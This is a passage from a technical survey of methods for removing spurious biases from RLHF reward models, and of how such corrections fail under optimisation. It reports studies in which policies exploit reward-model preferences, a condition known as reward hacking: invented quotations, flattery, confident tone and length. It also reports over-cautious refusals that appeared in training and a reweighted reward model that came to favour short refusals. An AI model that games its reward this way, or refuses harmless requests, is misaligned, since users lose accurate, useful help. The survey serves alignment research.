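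The training examples mattered as much as they do for projection. When Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe only on questions of opinion, it scored any agreement as sycophantic, so it would have penalised agreeing that the earth is round. They added questions with known answers and labelled agreement sycophantic only when the user was wrong. But their poem test has no correct answers, so it can't show whether useful agreement survived. Fein and colleagues found that useful agreement suffered, and their result deserves more weight because they measured both useful and sycophantic agreement.

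### Labels needed and accuracy kept

The edits need little data. Fein and colleagues built most of their probes from 500 examples per benchmark, and used 1,172 for BIG-bench. They didn't need new human preferences, because a template can add a hedge and a language model can lengthen a solution.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit, 69.3% after the length edit, 70.1% after the hedging edit and 69.3% after the team combined the edits. The team describes these results as no worse than the original within a margin of 5 points. That margin is wide, since it equals the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard, but the losses were small. The length edit reduced accuracy most in the DeBERTa and AllenAI models, by about 2 points.

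They also tested the length edit with best-of-64 selection, using fresh probes for each kind of prompt. On 512 open-ended prompts, the edit reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues' fitted curve cut the pooled correlation on these answers from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, to 0.12.

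On mathematics problems, the answers the edited models selected were correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% before the edit and 61.2% with the fitted curve. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. On the open-ended prompts, four of the five edited models chose answers that beat the original model's choices in length-controlled comparisons, but the edited AllenAI model's choices won 46.2% of the time.

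The probes for the open-ended prompts came from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. This natural comparison produced the overcorrection in the two-activation example. A length-controlled judge would probably not detect that a useful long answer had lost credit. The paper does not report training a policy on the edited rewards.

### Suppressing neurons

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edited individual neurons throughout the model instead of a direction in its last layer. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they computed the rank correlation between every neuron's activation and each of five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median activation. A fixed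 neuron has the same value for both answers in a comparison, so it can't favour either one.

The team applied this to two reward models, fixing 1.7% of the neurons in GRM (2 billion parameters) and 0.085% of those in the larger FsfairX. They used the two models to label training pairs for DPO. The share of pairs in which the longer answer won fell from 54.9% to 51.7% with GRM but rose from 63.2% to 63.4% with FsfairX. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

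Shinoda and colleagues rightly emphasise that their method avoids the losses on easy comparisons that a length penalty and Huang and colleagues' curve cause, but for FsfairX this is mainly because the edit did very little. Policies trained on the edited models' labels mostly had higher win rates on AlpacaEval. Some of these gains could be chance, because policies trained with FsfairX also improved even though the bias in its labels had hardly changed. Shinoda and colleagues warn that choosing the number of neurons on a small validation set risks overfitting.

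### Sparse features

A neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so suppressing it can also remove information about quality. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, so each feature tends to represent one recognisable thing.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used publicly available autoencoders to remove reward models' preference for Markdown. They generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, found the ten features that responded most consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. The features most closely tied to formatting were mostly in the first few layers. The autoencoders came from the base language model and reproduced the reward models' activations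 well only in the first ten layers, so this approach suits surface attributes better than something like flattery.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, worked with reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They trained their own autoencoders, labelled the steps that were wrong but had high scores, and selected the features whose activity differed most between those steps and the rest. To score a new step, they set the selected features to each of their typical values and averaged the resulting rewards, giving common values more weight, so that the step's own values for these features no longer affect its score.

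Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K when the corrected scores guided the search for solutions. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores. The method needs labels showing which steps are wrong, and a feature that appears mostly in wrong steps may be a symptom of the error rather than a spurious attribute.

### Editing the final weights

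*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final weights w. For each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, it estimates a direction and stores an edit. Given a new set of answers, it picks the edits for the attributes that most affect those answers' rewards, and it needs no labels showing which answers are better. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. Style always favours the wrong answer in those comparisons, so a model that had begun to penalise style would also gain accuracy.

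The results from policy training are more convincing. Before training, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words, and an AI judge rated their quality at 4.24 out of 10. After training on one of the original reward models, they averaged 331 words and scored 4.29. After training on its edited version, they averaged 285 words and scored 4.53. A second policy also wrote shorter answers when trained with the edited reward, at about the same quality.

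### When to use a linear edit

A linear edit is the right choice when the developer has the model's weights, can't retrain it, and can write pairs of answers that differ in the attribute and little else. Such pairs can be written for padding, hedging phrases and formatting. The two-classifier test is a quick first check. If the first classifier finds the attribute easily and the second does little better than guessing, one direction probably encodes the attribute.

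A failed edit can look successful if the developer measures only the bias, as the sycophancy results show. The developer should also measure cases where the attribute is justified, such as agreement with a correct user or a long answer to a question that needs one. If both measurements fall, the removed direction includes something useful, and the developer needs better pairs or a different method.

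The strength α also needs tuning for each model. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had the answer right. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based one. Setting α to 0.5 left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero in both models.

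## Testing a corrected reward under optimisation

Developers have mostly judged corrections by how the corrected reward model scores existing answers. But a policy trained on the corrected reward writes new answers, and training shifts them towards whatever the reward model still scores highly. A correction that looks perfect on existing answers can therefore fail in training.

### A worked example

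Take two spurious attributes, length l and expressed confidence c, meaning how sure an answer sounds. Measure both in standard deviations from the starting policy's averages, and suppose they have a correlation of −0.5 in its answers. A negative correlation is realistic, because language models often add hedges and qualifications when they are unsure. The reward model has learned to favour both attributes:

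r = 0.9l + 0.6c.

The optimised policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). If the attributes are normally distributed, this shifts the average of each one by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. With β = 1,

- average length shifts by 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6
- average confidence shifts by 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.15.

The reward model favours confident answers, but the policy hardly becomes more confident, because the reward for length leads it to write longer answers, which tend to be hedged.

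Now the developer removes the reward for length completely, leaving r = 0.6c. Average length shifts by −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, and average confidence shifts by 0.6, four times as much as before. The weight on confidence is 0.6 in both cases, so a fixed test set would show that the reliance on length had gone and the reliance on confidence had stayed the same. Confidence increases more under optimisation because the reward for length, which had limited the increase, is gone. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution.

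Substitution requires attributes that are correlated in the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues measured one such correlation in 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every post. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 109 to 140). A length penalty could therefore push a policy towards flattery.

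The link isn't stable, however. When the same models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, siding with the poster had no reliable association with length. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a link in the opposite direction in *Adversarial reward auditing*, where a policy trained to exploit a preference for wordy answers also became more sycophantic. A length correction might reduce flattery in that setting. The side effects of a correction depend on how the attributes are correlated in the particular policy's answers.

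### Five possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same starting policy with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the policies differ in average true quality, and whether they differ in the average of any spurious attribute other than the targeted one.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious attributes |
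|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | No change | No change |

Under "no effect", the policy's answers may well have become shorter, but not better or worse.

These definitions count a change in either direction. A length correction that also made the policy less sycophantic, without improving quality, would be classed as substitution, which is a loose use of the word. Developers should look at the direction of each change as well as its size. The definitions also leave out changes in partly informative attributes, so they can miss some of the damage a correction does.

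### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always tell apart success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for any score based on the original rewards, the corrected rewards, the attributes and even the true quality of the test answers. Such scores include accuracy, correlation with length and the splits by style in RM-Bench.

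The proof keeps the test set and both rewards the same and changes only the starting policy. The original reward is l + c + q, where q is true quality, and the correction removes l. In the test set, the three quantities are uncorrelated. In the starting policies, length is correlated with confidence and quality to different degrees. This table applies the rule from the worked example, with β = 1:

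| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every test score is identical for all four policies, because nothing that goes into the score has changed. Knowing the true quality of the test answers doesn't help, since the cases differ only in how length, confidence and quality go together in the answers that the policy writes. If both correlations are zero, the correction has no effect, and the test scores are still the same. (The paper sets the correlation between length and confidence to +0.5 instead of −0.5, so confidence falls, but the argument works with either sign.)

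The theorem shows that a test score can mislead, but not how often. In *Rethinking reward model evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and then optimised policies against them. According to Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. A fixed test set is therefore useful for discarding poor reward models, but it isn't enough to confirm that a correction worked.

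The proof also relies on the test answers not coming from the starting policy. If the starting policy generated them and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the optimised policy's averages without any training by weighting each answer by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the weights average one for each prompt.

Weighting answers works only under mild optimisation. For the original reward in the worked example, with β = 1, 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 530 answers from the optimised policy. With β = 0.2, a million weighted answers are less informative than a single answer from the optimised policy, because nearly all the weight falls on a handful of extreme answers.

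### What a developer has to measure instead

A second theorem shows that a developer can determine the outcome by measuring average true quality and the average of every listed spurious attribute in the answers of both optimised policies. The outcomes are defined by these quantities, so the theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. It also applies to DPO, where the developer can compare a policy trained with a length term to one trained without it.

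The measurements have three weaknesses:

- The developer needs a measure of true quality, which is what the reward model was supposed to provide.
- The conclusion covers only the listed attributes. Someone who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution among those three and nothing else.
- Averages hide some changes. A policy that becomes more confident on half the prompts and less confident on the other half shows no change overall.

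Sampling noise also shifts every average, so the developer has to set a tolerance. With a threshold of about two standard errors, a developer who tracks ten unrelated attributes has a 40% chance of flagging at least one that hasn't changed.

### Why the scale of the reward matters

Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, so benchmark accuracy stays the same, but in training it has the same effect as doubling β. A correction usually changes the spread of the rewards, which can change how far a policy moves from its starting point, regardless of which attributes the corrected reward favours.

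The effect can make a perfect correction look harmful. In the earlier example, the biased reward was q + 0.5l, and quality and length had a correlation of 0.4. With β = 1, optimising this reward raises average quality by 1.2. Subtracting 0.5l leaves q, the ideal reward, but optimising q raises average quality by only 1.0, so the correction counts as an overcorrection under the definitions above.

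The corrected rewards have a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 1.28, so the policy moves less (the KL divergence is 0.50 instead of 0.83). If the developer multiplies the corrected reward by 1.28 to restore the spread, quality rises by 1.28, more than it did with the biased reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of rescaling. Many training pipelines also divide rewards by their current spread, which changes the effective β again, so developers should record the spread during training too.

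### A length penalty that made a policy worse

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how they score relative to one another. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, with four random seeds for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

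They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which the policies answered in their own words. The policies also gave a probability that each TriviaQA answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
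| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. But on TriviaQA, the policy trained with the heaviest penalty was wrong much more often and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change.

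Lamparth and colleagues class this as harmful substitution. Their explanation is that reward models favour confident answers and hedges take up tokens, so under a length penalty, a policy that drops its hedges scores higher for confidence and is penalised less for length. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended on how confident the trained policies' answers were.

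The figures also fit other explanations. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the increase in the gap between them comes from lost accuracy. The team didn't measure whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy, though they think this unlikely. Whatever the mechanism, the penalty did damage that would not show up in response length or MMLU scores.

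Sycophancy showed no clear trend. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policies switched to a wrong one 58%, 65% and 60% of the time as λ rose. The starting policy already did so 65% of the time, which may have left little room for an increase.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and with λ = 4 the changes are at or near the edge of statistical significance. The experiment covers one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts, and a single AI judge graded the TriviaQA answers. Confidence may not be the only attribute the policy can substitute, since a separate audit found that this reward model also rewards other attributes that an AI judge disfavours.

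Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made similar observations earlier, in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They trained three policies using PPO with a length penalty, but GPT-4's preference for the answers still declined late in training. The remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, which a length penalty doesn't address. The paper shows this through examples and doesn't compare refusals with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals. Their own method, which penalises a change in the activity of the network's final layer, outperformed the length penalty.

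*A whac-a-mole dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) is a more controlled precedent from image classification. The classifiers in the study could rely on more than one misleading cue, and correcting for a labelled cue made them rely more on an unlabelled one.

### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-64 selection to re-test two length corrections: the fitted curve from Huang and colleagues and the linear edit to the reward model's last layer. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt. They fitted the corrections on some prompts and measured the results on others.

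The curve brought the pooled correlation on open-ended prompts close to zero, as it was designed to. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation, which selection acts on, rose from 0.103 to 0.116 across the five reward models. In the table, a positive correlation means that the model tends to score longer answers higher. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the chosen answers with those the uncorrected model chose, so 50% means no improvement.

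| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | With curve | With linear edit | Win rate with curve (%) | Win rate with linear edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI 8B (Llama) | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork 8B (Llama) | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
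| Skywork 0.6B (Qwen) | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

With the curve, all four recent models favoured shorter answers, though only one of them had done so before. On school mathematics problems, the recent models started with almost no preference about length (between −0.02 and +0.03), and the curve made them favour longer solutions (between +0.07 and +0.15). The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the accuracy of the other four changed by less than one point.

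A single curve for all prompts can cause both errors, as in the earlier example of the router question and the contract summary. For instance, if harder mathematics problems get longer solutions and lower scores, subtracting the curve rewards length.

The linear edit did better than the curve on four of the five models and worse on the fifth, the AllenAI model. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero on all five. Its direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt, which may explain much of the advantage. Three people who worked on the edit also worked on the re-test.

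The re-test is stronger evidence about correlations than about quality. The curve's win rates are all within two points of 50%, and a length-controlled win rate can shift when answers get shorter or longer. The team used the curve's standard settings for every reward model, although Huang and colleagues leave some tuning to the user. The team also didn't measure confidence or other untargeted attributes here, so they can't tell whether the losses come from overcorrection or substitution.

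### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show success. The works fall into three groups.

Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the corrections: the fitted curve and the linear edit (both according to the re-test), the balanced datasets in two other papers, and the length term for DPO. In a summarisation experiment with β = 0.05, the length term lowered the win rate from about 0.56 to about 0.45. Park and colleagues describe this difference as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting had only one training run, so neither conclusion is secure.

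Twelve more, including ODIN, ALBM and the MMD penalty, optimised a policy and reported better results, but they didn't measure enough untargeted attributes to rule out side effects. One of them, *Robust reward modeling via causal rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), also measured how often the chosen answers refused harmless requests, and found a rate 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with the uncorrected reward model. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of an optimised policy. None of the 30 measured confidence in an optimised policy's answers.

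Many of the twelve reported improvements may be real even though the evidence doesn't establish them, and most of these papers appeared before anyone had proposed this standard. But an unmeasured side effect can be large, as one of the thirteen papers shows.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed the weights of the training pairs for a 9-billion-parameter reward model to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 44.3% to 57.9%, and overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. But in the part of the benchmark that tests for unnecessary refusals, accuracy on the easy comparisons fell by 44 points. The new weights had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the model came to favour short refusals.

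They could see this only because RM-Bench happens to include harmless requests. A second version, with separate targets for the benchmark's domains, raised overall accuracy from 67.7% to 69.8%. On RewardBench 2, which wasn't among the targets, it lost 4.0 points, while the first version lost 2.2.

### A checklist

Best-of-N selection is enough for a first pass through these checks, since it requires no training. A short reinforcement-learning run is a stronger test.

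1. **Optimise against the corrected reward.** Run the same optimisation on the original and corrected rewards and compare the answers. Judge quality by something independent of the reward, such as questions with known answers, human ratings or an AI judge that doesn't use the reward's criteria.

2. **Use at least two starting policies from different model families.** The cases in the proof differ only in the starting policy, so a success with one policy may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested *BiasReducer* on a Qwen policy and a Llama policy.

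3. **Track attributes that the correction doesn't target.** Measure at least length, confidence and agreement with mistaken users in the optimised answers, and preferably formatting and refusals as well. Include factual questions with free-form answers, because multiple-choice accuracy didn't reveal the damage in the GRPO run.

4. **Report the scale of the reward.** Give the standard deviation of the rewards on the same answers before and after the correction. Then rescale the corrected reward to the original spread, or compare policies at the same KL divergence.

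5. **Sweep the strength of the correction.** Try several strengths between none and full, with the spread of the rewards held constant. In the example with q + 0.5l, quality rises by 1.20 with no correction, 1.28 when the developer subtracts half the fitted slope, and 1.18 when the developer subtracts all of it. If a partial correction beats none, the full one was too strong. If no strength helps, the attribute probably carries real information about quality, and the developer needs a method that separates the two.

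The sweep should record quality throughout training as well as the targeted attribute. In the mathematics experiment with a frozen critic, Li and colleagues also tried two intermediate correction strengths, at which solution length changed by only −4% and +13%. A strength between those two would have kept length roughly constant. The full correction had the highest accuracy for most of its run, but its accuracy then collapsed. A developer who looked only at length, or only at the best checkpoint, would therefore have chosen the wrong strength.

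## Biases that nobody has listed

A length penalty, a second output or an edit to activations removes an attribute that somebody has already identified. The case for worrying about the others rests on four claims:

1. A correction needs an attribute that the developer can measure or write into an answer.
2. Somebody must first have suggested that attribute.
3. If all the raters share a bias, they never disagree over it, so nothing in the labels marks it as a bias.
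4. The bias therefore stays in the reward, and correcting for another attribute may strengthen it through bias substitution.

The claim about measurement holds for nearly every method covered so far. Even *BiasReducer*, from September 2026, starts from seven attributes that earlier work had shown to influence reward models and AI judges. Shen and colleagues did not measure length, but their small model picks up whatever is easiest to learn, whether or not it is useful. Lu and colleagues' decoder needs no named attribute either, but it relies on style being unrelated to the prompt.

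If raters favour confident answers, anyone who thinks to check will find that the more confident answer wins more often in the labels, but the labels can't show whether the raters are wrong. A reward model can also have biases that its raters lack, because it generalised badly or because it started from a language model with biases of its own. Comparing the model's choices with people's can reveal those biases.

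The last claim is only a possibility, because correcting for length could also weaken an unlisted bias. The developer can't tell which happened without tracking the unlisted attribute.

### An audit of a leading reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for unlisted biases in the Llama-based 8B Skywork model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They gave a language model sampled answers with their rewards, but no list of attributes to check. For each attribute the model proposed, another model rewrote answers to include it. They measured how much the reward changed and how often an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the rewritten answer. They counted the attribute as a bias if the reward rose and the judge preferred the answer without the attribute.

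Seventeen candidates reached the final test on new prompts, and ten met both conditions. The table shows five of the ten. The ranges cover three language models that each did the rewriting separately.

| Attribute added | Subject of the questions | Change in reward | Judge prefers altered answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2 |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8 to 18 |
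| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11 to 12 |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17 to 26 |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21 to 57 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, a gain of 1.2 means that people would choose the triple-spaced text about 77% of the time, but the judge chose it 2% of the time.

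The quotations were invented. In one example, a user asked whether a newspaper had printed a correction, and the original answer said it couldn't provide that information. The rewritten answer added that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said "That's false." The team then wrote a broader attribute by hand, specific but subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 on average, but the judge preferred the altered answers only 16% of the time. The search had therefore found one case of a wider preference for invented detail, and correcting only for quotations would leave the rest of that preference in place.

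Across the study's 20 topics, the effect of triple spaces ranged from +2.4 for conspiracy theories to −3.7 for requests to draft a workplace email. It was clearly positive in 11 topics and clearly negative in 7. The average is about +0.07, so a developer who pooled the topics would conclude that the reward model ignores spacing.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these biases would show up in a trained policy. None of the answers they sampled had triple spaces. If the starting policy writes them once in a billion answers, optimisation with β = 1 would raise that to about three in a billion. By contrast, 6% of the sampled answers about conspiracy theories already suggested professional help. If answers with and without the suggestion are otherwise alike, a reward gain of 2.8 would raise that share to about 52%.

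Some of the ten attributes may not be faults. For example, some readers would welcome advice to seek help if a subject distresses them. The team decided which attributes counted as faults using the judge's opinion and a manual check, in which they dropped candidates they thought people wouldn't mind.

### Leanings inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They found that some of a reward model's preferences come from its base model, the language model it was fine-tuned from, rather than from the raters.

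They scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then used word lists from psychology to compare words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "love". Across 27 positive wordings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring words included, on average, five about relationships and none about achievement. The Llama-based models' top ten included an average of 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

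The same difference appears in the probabilities that the base models give to these words before any preference training. To see whether preference training would remove it, the team trained reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one on each base, differed clearly even after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may also preserve its biases.

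Scores on one-word answers are weak evidence of how a model scores full ones, and the team trained no policy on these rewards. Neither leaning is a mistake in the way that rewarding a fabricated quotation is, but each gives the reward model a preference that no rater expressed. A developer who examines only the preference data will not find it. Comparing reward models trained on the same labels but built on different base models can reveal it, unless the base models all lean the same way.

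### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

Some methods try to remove spurious attributes without naming them. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that an answer moved to another prompt keeps its length, bold text and stock phrases but loses its usefulness. For example, two answers about garlic are equally useless to someone who wants to reset a router, so a reward model that scores one of them higher is probably rewarding something other than usefulness.

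For each prompt in the training data, they borrow the preferred and rejected answers from two other prompts. This gives four off-topic answers and 14 new comparisons:

- In eight, one of the prompt's own answers beats a borrowed one.
- In six, two borrowed answers tie.

For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest at d = 0, where it is 0.69. If the model scores one borrowed answer 0.7 higher than the other because it is longer, the loss rises to 0.75.

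The team trained on 700,000 original pairs and 1.7 million of the new comparisons, leaving out those that an ordinary reward model already got right. Their model reads both answers together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each one separately. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

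Policies optimised against the new model also did better on AlpacaEval. With best-of-64 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The uncontrolled win rate, which doesn't favour shorter answers, rose from 57.6% to 63.0%, even though the answers were 41% shorter. With DPO, the uncontrolled win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. A policy trained with ODIN, which corrects for length alone, had a lower uncontrolled win rate (37.1%) but scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (8.39 against 8.31 out of 10).

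The most direct evidence that the method can correct for a bias nobody named comes from a test with a planted bias. The team added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data and gave the method no information about the phrase. They then put the phrase in front of some of a policy's answers and ran best-of-N selection. The robust model chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one.

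The method can't remove a bias that depends on the prompt. For example, an answer that endorses a user's false belief no longer endorses it when paired with another prompt, so labelling it a tie there teaches the reward model nothing about flattery. The preference for triple spaces would also be hard to remove this way, because triple spaces raise the reward on some topics and lower it on others, and the effect nearly averages out over random prompts.

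Even a bias that doesn't depend on the prompt can survive. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to every off-topic answer and 5 + q + 0.5l to every on-topic one, where q is quality and l is length, as in the worked example. All borrowed answers then tie at 0, and an on-topic answer scores higher unless it is exceptionally poor or short. The model therefore satisfies all 14 comparisons and keeps its entire length bias for the answers that a policy would write.

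The paper offers a proof that the new data removes the influence of prompt-independent attributes. But the original pairs are still in the training data, and in them longer answers are still labelled better more often, so any improvement must come from how the network generalises. The ties, which seem the most direct part of the method, contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate after DPO was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher. The comparisons with borrowed answers probably account for most of the improvement, because in them a long, well-formatted answer often loses.

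### Listing what should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2026) introduces Crome, a method that lists the attributes that should affect the reward. For each prompt, a language model names a few, such as accuracy or conciseness. Crome then rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on one of these attributes, or the rejected answer to make it better. It trains the reward model to score the original above the worsened version and the improved version above the original. To discourage reliance on other attributes, it also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.

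This table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, for models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that read both answers together:

| Reward model | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Wrong-prompt pairs (RRM) | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The advantage over RRM was smaller, at 2.0 points, when the models scored each answer separately. Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on prompts and answers changed in ways that don't affect the meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the other models on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, none of which it had seen in training. In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's 45.5% of the time and RRM's to Crome's 22.0% of the time, and the rest were ties.

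Crome uses a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, instead of starting from a list of biases. If that list includes a confident tone, Crome trains the reward model to favour confidence. The main results used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the lists and rewrites, and Crome led RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench. With Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, the lead was 2.6 points.

Rewriting can also reintroduce spurious attributes. In the paper's example about global warming, the more accurate version is also longer, so the reward model can learn to favour length along with accuracy. The tie pairs discourage this only under unrelated questions, and a reward model can also satisfy them by ignoring off-topic answers.

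The paper includes a theorem that the error in the learned reward grows mainly with the number of relevant attributes and only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. If the theorem applied to real text, thousands of unlisted spurious attributes would do little harm. But it assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one, and according to another part of the paper, it sometimes does.

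### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same labels and use their average or lowest score. The models make different random errors, so any one model's mistakes are harder for a policy to exploit. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) surveys several studies of ensembles, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), and concludes that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

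An ensemble of reward models can't remove errors that all its members share. Suppose each of five reward models scores an answer as q + 0.5l, where q is quality and l is length, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45 but leaves 0.5l unchanged. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove it either, because every score includes the same 0.5l.

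Ensembles can help with biases that the members don't share. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model would disagree about "freedom" and "love", and a developer could investigate the difference or reduce the reward wherever the two scores are far apart. Reward models that were all based on Gemma would probably agree with each other. Using different base models doesn't remove a bias in the labels, since every member learns from them.

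### How an automated search works

An automated search doesn't remove a bias, but it can supply the name that the other methods need. The audit by Wang and colleagues went through these steps:

1. **Sample answers.** They wrote 20 topics by hand and had a language model generate prompts for each. Six language models of different sizes answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
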